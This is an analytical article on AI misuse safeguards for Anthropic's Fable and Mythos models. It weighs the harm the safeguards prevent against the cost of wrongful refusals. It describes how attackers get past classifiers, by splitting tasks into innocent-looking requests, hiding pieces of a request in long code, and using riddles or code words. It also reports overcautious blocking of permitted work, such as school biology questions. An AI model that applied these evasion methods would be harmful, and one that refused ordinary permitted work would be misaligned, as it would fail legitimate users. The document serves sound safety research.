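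Together with better classifiers, this change cut cybersecurity interventions by about 60% per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fable 5.1 was about as hard for an automated attacker to break as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on known flaws, but never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. It did report ten cases in which its testers split a task into requests that looked defensive or educational and that Anthropic's policy allows. A classifier that judges each request separately is likely to miss the purpose of such a series.

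The biology safeguards improved in a similar way. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define permitted content, consulted experts on them and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and ambiguous research, but gave no recall figure. The fall is good evidence that the safeguards are now less of a burden, but it doesn't show how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up.

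The designs change the threshold formula as follows.

| Design | H, the harm to a legitimate user | B, the benefit of stopping a malicious one | *p*, the probability of malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Falls to the gap between the two models | Falls if the weaker model also helps attackers | Unchanged |
| Safe completion | Falls to the value of the missing details | Falls if the answer leaks something useful | Unchanged, but matters less |
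| Two-stage screening | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises for flagged requests and falls for the rest |
| Trusted access | Unchanged for those it rejects | Unchanged | Falls for verified users |

### Trusted access and the people it leaves out

Some legitimate work looks exactly like misuse, and even a very good classifier can't distinguish the two from the content alone. Trusted access deals with this by gathering information about the user. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives security teams looser safeguards for defensive work, and its Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for professional biology.

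Such programmes can take time to reach the people they are for. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to join a programme within weeks. By September 1, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program but had not yet opened it to scientists in general. Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations, although Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites both life scientists and security teams to apply. Anthropic's announcement of the programmes for Mythos 5.1 gives neither an approval rate nor a typical waiting time, so outsiders cannot tell how many legitimate applicants the company turns away.

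Students, independent researchers and small laboratories are likely to find it hardest to prove who they are, and people in some countries may be unable to apply even if they can prove it. These exclusions raise the false positive rate in the formulas. Stolen or borrowed credentials lower recall because they let malicious users pass the check. The next table adds both problems to the earlier example.

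| Verification | Malicious applicants rejected | Legitimate applicants rejected | Worth verifying if the malicious share is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 90% | 5% | 1 in 12,900 and 1 in 110 |
| With stolen credentials | 45% | 5% | 1 in 6,400 and 1 in 590 |
| With many people excluded | 90% | 40% | 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 170 |
| With both problems | 45% | 40% | 1 in 1,070 and 1 in 950 |

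Either problem alone leaves a wide range in which verification is worthwhile, but the two together leave almost none. Even if 1 applicant in 1,000 is malicious, verification saves only about $30 per applicant compared with turning everyone away.

A company can limit the damage from stolen credentials by lifting as few safeguards as possible. Participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program get looser biology safeguards and keep all the others, so a thief who takes over a biologist's account gains no extra help with hacking. Anthropic can also monitor how participants use their verified accounts, though they would lose some more of their privacy.

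The objection about exclusion is harder to answer. Rejected applicants can still use Fable with its fallback, so the programme leaves them no worse off. But it may remove the pressure to improve the public safeguards, because the large institutions whose complaints a company is most likely to hear will already have access. During the dispute over hidden limits, Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued more broadly that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress.

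One remedy is to restrict what people can do with the model instead of who can use it. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos and is open to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Customers benefit from the stronger model but can't ask it for an attack. This helps a company that has its own software far more than it helps a student without an Enterprise plan.

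Another is to require less proof for less dangerous access. The Cyber Verification Program at first reduced safeguards only for Opus and Sonnet models, which are weaker than Mythos. If a weaker model cut the expected loss from a malicious user in the example to a tenth, the testing threshold would rise to about 1 in 1,300. A company could then give students that model without verification if fewer than 1 in 1,300 of them meant harm, and still require it for the strongest model.

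## How much harm safeguards prevent in absolute terms

People who disagree about how strict safeguards should be are often making different guesses about the same facts. Someone who thinks a safeguard prevents a disaster every few decades will accept far more false positives than someone who thinks it prevents almost nothing. Knowing the baseline risk and the share of it that the safeguard removes would settle much of this dispute. Companies have measured that share in some detail, at least in tests, but estimates of the baseline risk are mostly guesswork.

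### From refusal rates to expected frequencies

Most safety benchmarks give a model a fixed set of harmful prompts and count how many it refuses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 79% of them reduce safety to a pass-or-fail rate, while only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. It proposes weighting the failures by how common such requests are in real use:

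expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The paper applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, using prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The last two columns of the table follow from the paper's refusal rates and prevalences.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 | 489 |
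| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 | 1,331 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,500 | 6,400 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,000 | 50,300 |

The refusal rates are all above 80%, but the model would answer about 800 times as many requests for sexual content as requests about self-harm. (The paper reports 11,500 and 1,200 answers for the last two rows, but those results follow only if the two rows' prevalences are swapped. The spread would then be about 1,000-fold.) If the model would otherwise have answered every request, the last column is the ARR per million requests. Self-harm has the lowest absolute reduction even though its relative reduction is the highest.

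These figures are counts of answers, most of which do no harm. The paper also estimates the harm from copyright infringement, using GPT-4 Turbo. The model failed on 0.6% of copyright prompts, about 1% of real queries look like jailbreaks, and perhaps 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action. On a platform with 3.6 million queries a year, these rates imply about 0.4 legal cases a year, or roughly $14,000 in damages at $31,600 a case. Treating every infringement as a legal case would make the estimate 500 times too high.

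Total harm also depends on how many people use a model. In the paper's tests of conversations about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of harm among American teenagers was still about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more of them use ChatGPT.

### An expected-harm model for cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues estimate harm directly, as

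expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

The analysis starts from an estimate by other researchers that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate draws on surveys of victims in Britain and the United States and on what organisations spend on security. The choice of source matters a lot, because victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

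The model then divides the total among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% chance of success and $4 million of harm per success, which makes $100 billion a year. If anyone could use an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they assume there would be 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these 5,000 extra attempts would succeed, adding $12 billion. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs.

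Across all ten kinds of attack, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues then multiply this total by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model.

| Release | Multiplier | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
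| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

On these figures, adding safety filters to a public model prevents $28.6 billion of harm a year, a relative reduction of 42%. But Anterola and colleagues warn that the multipliers are priors, their own starting assumptions, which nobody has measured. The 42% is therefore an assumption about safeguards, and the absolute figure also carries all the uncertainty in the estimated cost of cybercrime. The filters prevent $5.7 billion of harm a year if cybercrime costs $100 billion, and $57 billion if it costs $1 trillion.

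There are also reasons to think the total is too high. Most of the extra harm comes from phishing and other simple crimes, for which attackers can most easily use another tool, so it would still be $49.9 billion even if the AI model never completed the simulated network attack. The calculation also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. If that help cancelled three quarters of the harm from simple attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

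The chance of success is uncertain too. When Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of getting through each phase of a network attack, they get 8.4% instead of 60%, and they do not resolve the sevenfold gap. On the other hand, full automation might increase the number of attempts by far more than 10%. The model helps show which inputs matter, but its dollar totals are too uncertain to set a treatment threshold.

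### Why biology has no comparable estimate

Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number for biology because expert estimates of the three inputs can't be checked against data on actual attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed one succeed from start to finish in modern times, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

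An attacker's chance of success can be modelled as the product of the chances of getting through each of six stages, from planning and obtaining materials to delivery and avoiding detection. Help with one stage therefore raises the overall chance only in proportion to how much it improves the chance at that stage. If an attacker already has an 80% chance of planning an attack correctly, perfect advice on planning raises the overall chance by only a quarter. Help with a stage where the attacker has a 1% chance could raise it a hundredfold.

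Language models have so far helped most with the stages that depend on information, but the hardest stages depend on materials and laboratory skill. Anterola and colleagues expect the protection this gives to weaken as AI starts to guide laboratory work. That protection may already be weaker than it looks, since an attacker with several ways to obtain materials needs only one to work.

Researchers can measure part of this effect with an uplift trial, which gives one group a language model and another only the internet. In 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. Among those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with the models to 6 points better.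 The trial found no uplift, but it could not rule out that the models nearly doubled the completion rate. Today's models are also much more capable than those tested.

Other trials have scored written plans. According to Anterola and colleagues, a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with and without a language model. In Anthropic's trials, access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and access to Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, but Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, and Anthropic published no confidence intervals. A plan with twice the score doesn't necessarily have twice the chance of working, so these ratios cannot replace the difference in completion rates needed to calculate an ARR.

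Even a very large trial would measure only what happens when people try. The baseline risk also depends on how many people with harmful aims would try, and no trial can recruit them.

### What a threat report can count

AI companies can detect some of those people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including Russian espionage and a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical. The report doesn't show how common malicious users are, because it gives neither their total number nor the number Anthropic failed to detect.

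The biology section shows how hard it is to decide what to count as attempted misuse. It presents five cases of scientists doing research that could help make medicines or weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Counting all 35 would greatly overstate the baseline, but counting none might miss the most serious case.

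The cases show in more detail how the share of harm prevented can vary. In one, virologists wanted help with a grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked every request connected with the application. The virologists' platform then began sending such requests to models with looser safeguards. The research went on, and Claude still helped to edit its written results. The absolute reduction in risk may therefore have been close to zero.

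In another case, a researcher working on bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and much less useful than a stronger model's would have been, so the classifiers probably did reduce the uplift. In two further cases, involving toxins and venoms, the classifiers hardly intervened, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

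Fraud is easier to count, since it has identifiable victims. The operators of the dating apps used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. That is not the number of people harmed because of Claude, since some would have met a fake persona written by a human or another model anyway, and others may have lost nothing.

Fable and Mythos are nearly absent from the report's cases, which is consistent with strong safeguards. But Fable was open to the public for only about a quarter of the period, and attackers who expected it to block them may have chosen another model.

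### What the classifier studies found

The best evidence on the share of harm that safeguards prevent comes from tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would make the protected model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying, and none got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict for real use.

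A later version was much more practical. It cut the success rate of a set of artificial jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate in real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, a number needed to harm (NNH) of about 260, and used 23.7% more compute.

The relative reduction on that test was about 94%. On a sample of prompts from the human testers, the prototype cut the success rate from about 14% to 0.5%, a relative reduction of 96%. The relative reductions are similar, but the absolute reduction was 81 points on the artificial set and 13.5 points on the human testers' prompts. This is mostly because the artificial set contained only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. The absolute reduction in a test like this depends on how the researchers chose the prompts, so it can't be used as the absolute risk reduction in real use.

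By 2026, attackers had found ways around these classifiers. Some split a request into pieces hidden across a long computer program, and others asked the model to answer in riddles or to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) responds with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. The paper then reduces the computation needed by screening in two stages, and finally by using a probe as the first stage, as Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards do. In its tests, a jailbreak is serious if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

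| System | Computing compared with the previous generation | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the previous generation added about 24% to computing use, as in 2025, the final system adds less than 1%. It would refuse one query in 2,000. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, so the number needed to harm (NNH), the number of queries per wrongful refusal, is at least 2,000.

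The gain in robustness is less certain, because it is estimated from one serious jailbreak. The 95% confidence interval for the final system's rate of serious jailbreaks runs from about 1 in 8 million attempts to 1 in 36,000, and the previous generation's runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 31,000. The final system may well be harder to break, but the two intervals overlap.

Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that scramble requests and answers to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A test that counts every bypass as a complete failure therefore understates the protection that safeguards provide.

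### Why retrying attackers lower the share prevented

Recall on a test set measures single attempts, whereas the ARR depends on whether the attacker eventually gets through. The earlier example of an attacker who needs 30 answers allowed either one try per request or unlimited tries, and real attackers probably fall somewhere in between. Let *r* be the recall and *q* the chance that an attacker tries again after being blocked. If each attempt is independent, the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

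(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* × *q*).

The next table gives the share of attackers the classifier stops. Its first column is the average number of attempts an attacker would make if they all failed, which is 1 / (1 − *q*).

| Attempts before giving up | Attackers stopped at 95% recall | Attackers stopped at 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 90% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 66% | 99% |
| 100 | 16% | 91% |
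| 1,000 | 2% | 50% |

Raising recall from 95% to 99.9% adds only about 5 percentage points of protection against people who ask once, as in the earlier worked example, but 75 points against people who would make 100 attempts. A company worried mainly about determined attackers should therefore value the last few points of recall much more than it would if everyone asked only once.

Lowering *q*, the chance that a blocked attacker tries again, also helps. Suppose attackers would make 100 attempts on average against a classifier with 95% recall. If each blocked attempt has a 10% chance of leading to a ban that the attacker can't get around, the share of attackers stopped rises from 16% to about 67%. But bans often don't last. In the chikungunya case, the platform's operator was back within days.

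Published results for Fable show how much the harm prevented depends on the attacker. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its cyber classifiers prevented all progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody was trying to evade them. An outside tester sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and it complied with none of them, even when the tester disguised them with any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

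Anthropic also ran a harder test, in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could rewind whenever it hit a block. The attacker succeeded 4.6% of the time against Fable 5 and 4.5% against Fable 5.1, according to Fable 5.1's system card. If each turn was independent, the success rate per turn was about 1 in 8,700, but an attacker with 4,000 turns would succeed about 37% of the time. Most of the tasks were simple, and at Fable 5's launch Anthropic had not seen a jailbreak succeed on more realistic ones.

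Outside testers had little success bypassing Fable 5.1's safeguards. Besides the work by Trajectory Labs described earlier, the security company 10a Labs sent 6,700 prompts without getting past them. However, the system card also reports that in longer test conversations about biological weapons, the share of safe responses fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1 through the API, and from 92% to 89% in Anthropic's own app. The safeguards' performance varies too much with the subject and length of the conversation to be summarized by a single recall figure.

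Attackers can also change what they ask for. Anthropic's threat report describes an Iranian group that was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine of the group's ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the group split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

### From red-teaming hours to estimated risk

Sharma and colleagues relate their results to harm with a simple model in which an attacker must complete a series of steps. Their best tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. If partial answers are useless and the steps are independent, an attacker who needs ten detailed answers gets them all 0.6% of the time. If partial answers are half as useful as detailed ones, the chance of completing all ten steps is about 11% of what it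 would be without the safeguard.

The result depends heavily on whether an attacker's success at each step is independent of the others. If one jailbreak works for either every step or none, 60% of attackers get everything they need. This is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller method. A company pays experts to break its safeguards and records how much effort it takes. It then uses that measurement in a model to estimate how many would-be attackers the safeguards would deter. The approach is promising because companies can measure hours of red-teaming much more easily than catastrophes.

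Cunningham and colleagues' testers found one serious jailbreak in about 1,736 hours. Suppose 100 people who are as skilled as the testers want to misuse the model, and they differ only in how long they persist.

| Hours before giving up | Attackers | Chance that each finds a jailbreak | Expected number who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.06% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 9 | 2.8% | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 44% | 0.44 |
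| Total | 100 | – | 0.75 |

The safeguard stops more than 99 of the 100, but the most persistent attacker accounts for more than half of the remaining risk. If that attacker is also the most capable of causing harm, the safeguard prevents a much smaller share of the harm than of the attempts.

The calculation also assumes that attackers keep their discoveries to themselves. The 100 people spend a total of 1,540 hours, so there is a 59% chance that at least one finds a jailbreak. If any jailbreak they find would spread to all the others before the company fixes it, the expected number who succeed rises from 0.75 to 59. The speed at which a company finds and fixes jailbreaks can therefore matter more than how rarely testers discover them.

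### What zero observed failures can show

Sometimes testers find nothing at all. Fable 5's bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The rule of three gives a limit on what this proves. If an event has a probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

upper 95% bound = 3 / *n*.

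With no jailbreak found in 1,000 hours of testing, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 hours, or about one every 330 hours. At that rate, another 1,000 hours of the same effort would have a 95% chance of finding one. The same holds for a test of any length, so finding no jailbreak never rules out that an equally large second effort would probably succeed. In Fable's case, the UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

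The same rule limits what the absence of catastrophes can show. Public chatbots have been widely available for about four years, and there is no known case of anyone using one to cause a biological catastrophe. The rule is a poor approximation for so few years, but the exact upper bound on the risk is still 53% a year. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 500 a year would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

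Measuring the risk per session instead of per year makes the number smaller without making it more reassuring. If 10 billion sessions have passed without a catastrophe, the risk is at most 3 in 10 billion per session. At that rate, another 10 billion sessions next year could still bring up to three catastrophes.

The absence of catastrophes also isn't enough to work out the absolute risk reduction (ARR). If the safeguards were running the whole time, the record is evidence only about the risk that remains with them in place. Open models provide better evidence about the risk without safeguards, because users can remove them. Someone who believed that a particular open model had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe each year should change their mind after two years without one, which would have had only a 1% chance of happening. The same two years would give little reason to revise an estimate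 of 1% a year. They would also be weak evidence about the risk from a newer, more capable model.

### From baseline risk to NNT

The following example works through the calculation for ransomware attacks on large companies. The figures for the extra attacks come from Anterola and colleagues, and the share stopped comes from the table on retrying attackers. The other figures are invented. The example assumes that all the extra attacks go through one AI company's model, which has 10 billion sessions a year.

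| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts per year without the safeguard | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 8.4% | 22% | 60% |
| Extra successful attacks per year | 84 | 1,100 | 6,000 |
| Attackers the safeguard stops | 16% | 66% | 99% |
| Stopped attackers who don't switch to another tool | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Attacks prevented per year | 1.3 | 360 | 5,900 |
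| NNT, in sessions | 7.4 billion | 28 million | 1.7 million |

The range of attempts reflects the uncertainty in the $500 billion baseline. The low and high chances of success are the two conflicting estimates for network attacks. In the middle column, the baseline risk is 1,100 attacks in 10 billion sessions, or about 1 in 9 million. The safeguard removes a third of that risk, so the absolute risk reduction (ARR) is about 1 in 28 million.

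The NNT varies more than 4,000-fold between the low and high columns. That probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because all four inputs would have to be at the same extreme at once. If each range were a 90% interval and the errors were independent and roughly symmetric on a log scale, the combined interval would span a factor of about 70. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because attackers who persist longer may also be more willing to switch tools.

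A wide range of estimates can still be enough to decide whether a safeguard is worth having. If the safeguard wrongly blocks one session in 2,000, it blocks about 3.7 million legitimate sessions per attack prevented in the low column, 14,000 in the middle one and 840 in the high one. If an attack does $4 million of harm, the safeguard is worth having in every column as long as a wrongful block costs the user less than about $1. In the middle column, that limit rises to about $290. The company would need a better estimate of the harm prevented only if a typical block cost between $1 and several thousand dollars.

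The easiest way for an AI company to narrow its estimate of how much harm a safeguard prevents is to study its own users. It can count in its logs how many times blocked attackers try again, and it can test whether they could get the same help from rival models. The number of attempts that would happen without any safeguard is much harder to learn, because the company would have to remove the safeguard to observe it directly.

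The risk estimates range more widely for biological weapons. Anthropic puts the risk of a catastrophe from new ones at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. If all of that risk came through one model with 10 billion sessions a year, and a safeguard halved it, the NNT would be between 10 trillion and 4 quadrillion sessions. The safeguard could still be worthwhile, because each harm prevented would be far worse than a ransomware attack.

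## What safeguards cost legitimate users

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable worked about as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. The 5% figure includes correct interventions, so false positives affected an even smaller share of sessions. But the rate varied widely between users, and a biologist might have lost access to Fable on most requests while a novelist never did.

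### How uneven the burden was

The next table shows one way an average of 5% could arise. All of its numbers are invented.

| Users | Share of all sessions | Their sessions with a fallback | Fallbacks per 100 sessions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life scientists | 3% | 90% | 2.7 |
| Security staff | 3% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Other programmers | 40% | 2% | 0.8 |
| Everyone else | 54% | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | – | 5.0 |

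Life scientists and security staff account for 6% of the sessions here and 84% of the fallbacks. The overall fallback rate can fall without any improvement in the classifier if these users leave. For example, if two thirds of the life scientists' sessions moved to another company's model, the rate would drop from 5.0% to 3.3%.

A small test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, to Fable 5 through Claude Code. Fable's safeguards blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

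| Subject | Questions blocked (of 15) |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how long muscles take to restore an energy store after hard exercise. School biology questions appear to have been blocked more often than virology questions, but with 15 of each, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The gap between biology and philosophy is far too large to be explained by chance. The classifier was tested at a single point in time, and the results look like those of the broad version that Anthropic used before its August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

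Security researchers had similar complaints. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable refused anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, told TechCrunch that asking the model to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. These reports seem to conflict with the exam test, in which none of the 15 computer security questions was blocked. Perhaps the classifier reacted to practical work with code and web pages but not to textbook questions. People also rarely post about requests that work, so the complaints are good evidence that such blocks happened but not of how often.

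The rate also depends on the mix of tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in a ten-test index run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. That is higher than Anthropic's 5%, probably because the index contains more science and programming than ordinary conversations do.

### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

Researchers often measure wrongful refusals with over-refusal benchmarks, collections of harmless requests that sound harmful. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything. OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues published in 2024, is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts that language models produced by rewording harmful requests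 into harmless ones. It also includes a harder set of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused.

Because the prompts are borderline on purpose, these benchmarks are useful for comparing two models, or one model before and after a change. They cannot give a refusal rate for ordinary use, which is

wrongful refusal rate = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *r*₀,

where *s* is the share of legitimate requests that are as tricky as the benchmark's, *r* is the refusal rate on the benchmark, and *r*₀ is the refusal rate on everything else. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the benchmark and nothing else. If one legitimate request in 1,000 is that tricky, the model wrongly refuses 0.01% of legitimate requests. For a toxicologist, half of whose questions might sound dangerous, the rate would be 5%.

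A good benchmark score can also mislead, because the benchmark doesn't measure *r*₀. A benchmark of dangerous-sounding prompts is unlikely to include a question about giraffes, so a classifier that blocked all school biology questions could still pass.

Anthropic runs a similar test for its system cards, using benign requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The results in the card for Fable 5.1 are very low. The table shows them beside the results for harmful requests in the same areas. Unlike the plain API, the app gives the model standing instructions.

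| Model | Benign requests refused, API | Benign requests refused, app | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.9% | 99.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

For Fable 5.1, the app's instructions prevent about 4.9 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and add 0.34 refusals per 100 benign ones. If one sensitive request in 1,000 is harmful, the instructions cause about 70 extra refusals for each harmful answer they prevent, fewer than most of the classifier settings in the Jev study.

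However, Anthropic ran these tests without its production classifiers, so they measure only how often the model itself refuses. Most of the complaints about Fable concern the classifiers. Anthropic's June system card reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Fable 5 in several areas while the classifiers were diverting almost every biology question. The report was accurate, but a biologist who read only that would not have expected the diversions.

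Another test in the Fable 5.1 card is closer to ordinary work. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, such as fixing a known flaw or responding to a break-in, and checked how many each newer model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. Using real sessions avoids the problem of deliberately tricky prompts, but the sample may miss people who had already stopped bringing such work to Claude. The result also depends on which sessions the language model classified as defensive.

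### What happens after a block

The mildest harm is a lost minute, when a user has to reword a question to get an answer. A fallback may not harm the user if the question was easy.

Blocks can do more damage when an AI agent is working through a long task unsupervised. According to Anthropic's help pages, if a developer using the API hasn't set up fallback, a flagged request returns a stop reason with status code 200, which normally means success. A program that checks only for error codes could treat the missing answer as a finished one. In the exam test, Claude Code returned an outright error, which can halt a larger job that depends on the answer. *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026) likewise reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

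Other users abandon the work or put it off. Until August, Fable often diverted even everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic narrowed the block that month but acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. A laboratory whose analysis Opus handles well loses almost nothing, while one that needs Fable has to wait for trusted access or a better classifier.

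Safeguards can also make a company lose the trust of people whose requests they never affected. In its account of Fable 5's hidden limits, *Behold Mythos!* quotes the blogger Robert Scoble as saying he had "never seen the AI community so angry" about a major release. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic had already faced a wave of complaints that year over quiet changes to Claude Code, which developers said had made the tool worse.

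Some users will move to another provider and lose whatever made Fable the better choice for them. Anthropic's fallback rate doesn't measure that loss, because their later requests never reach Anthropic.

The rates above don't measure what happens after a block, such as whether a doctor makes a slower or worse decision, a security team takes longer to fix a flaw, or an experiment starts late. A company could learn some of this from its own logs by comparing requests that scored just above the classifier's cut-off with requests that scored just below it. These requests are nearly alike, but the safeguard blocks only those above the cut-off, so it probably causes any sudden difference in what users do next. If 8% of users just below the cut-off give up on their task and 12% of users just above it do, the safeguard makes one in 25 of the users just above it give up. This method measures the safeguard's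 effect only for requests near the cut-off, and the company would have to ask users, or follow them for longer, to find out what happened to the abandoned work.

### Calculating a number needed to harm

A safeguard's NNH is 1 divided by the amount it adds to the rate of a side effect. Each NNH needs to be labeled with the side effect it counts and whether it is per request, task, session or user. The NNHs in the next table are calculated from published rates, on the assumption that the side effect would never happen without the safeguard.

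| Test or product | Side effect | Rate | NNH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch, all use | Fallback, including correct ones | Under 5% of sessions | More than 20 sessions |
| Fable 5.1 on office tasks | Fallback or termination | 15 of 324 attempts | About 22 attempts |
| Fable 5.1 on office tasks | Termination | 4 of 324 attempts | 81 attempts |
| Fable 5.1 in the app, without classifiers | Refusal | 0.34% of benign requests on sensitive subjects | About 290 requests |
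| Fable 5 on college medicine questions | Block | 8 of 15 questions | About 2 questions |
| Fable 5 on high-school biology questions | Block | 15 of 15 questions | 1 question |

The office tasks come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which an agent must complete jobs across 32 applications. Anthropic ran it with Fable 5.1's production safeguards on. In 11 of the 324 attempts, Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work, and in four the classifiers ended the attempt. The benchmark tests ordinary work, so these were presumably all false positives. Four terminations are too few for a precise estimate, so the NNH for termination could be anywhere from about 30 to 300.

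Longer jobs give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. The Toolathlon attempts averaged about 24 turns. If the risk per turn stayed the same, a job ten times as long would have a 38% chance of at least one intervention and a 12% chance of termination. So a rate that looks tolerable for a short task could be a serious nuisance for someone who leaves an agent running overnight.

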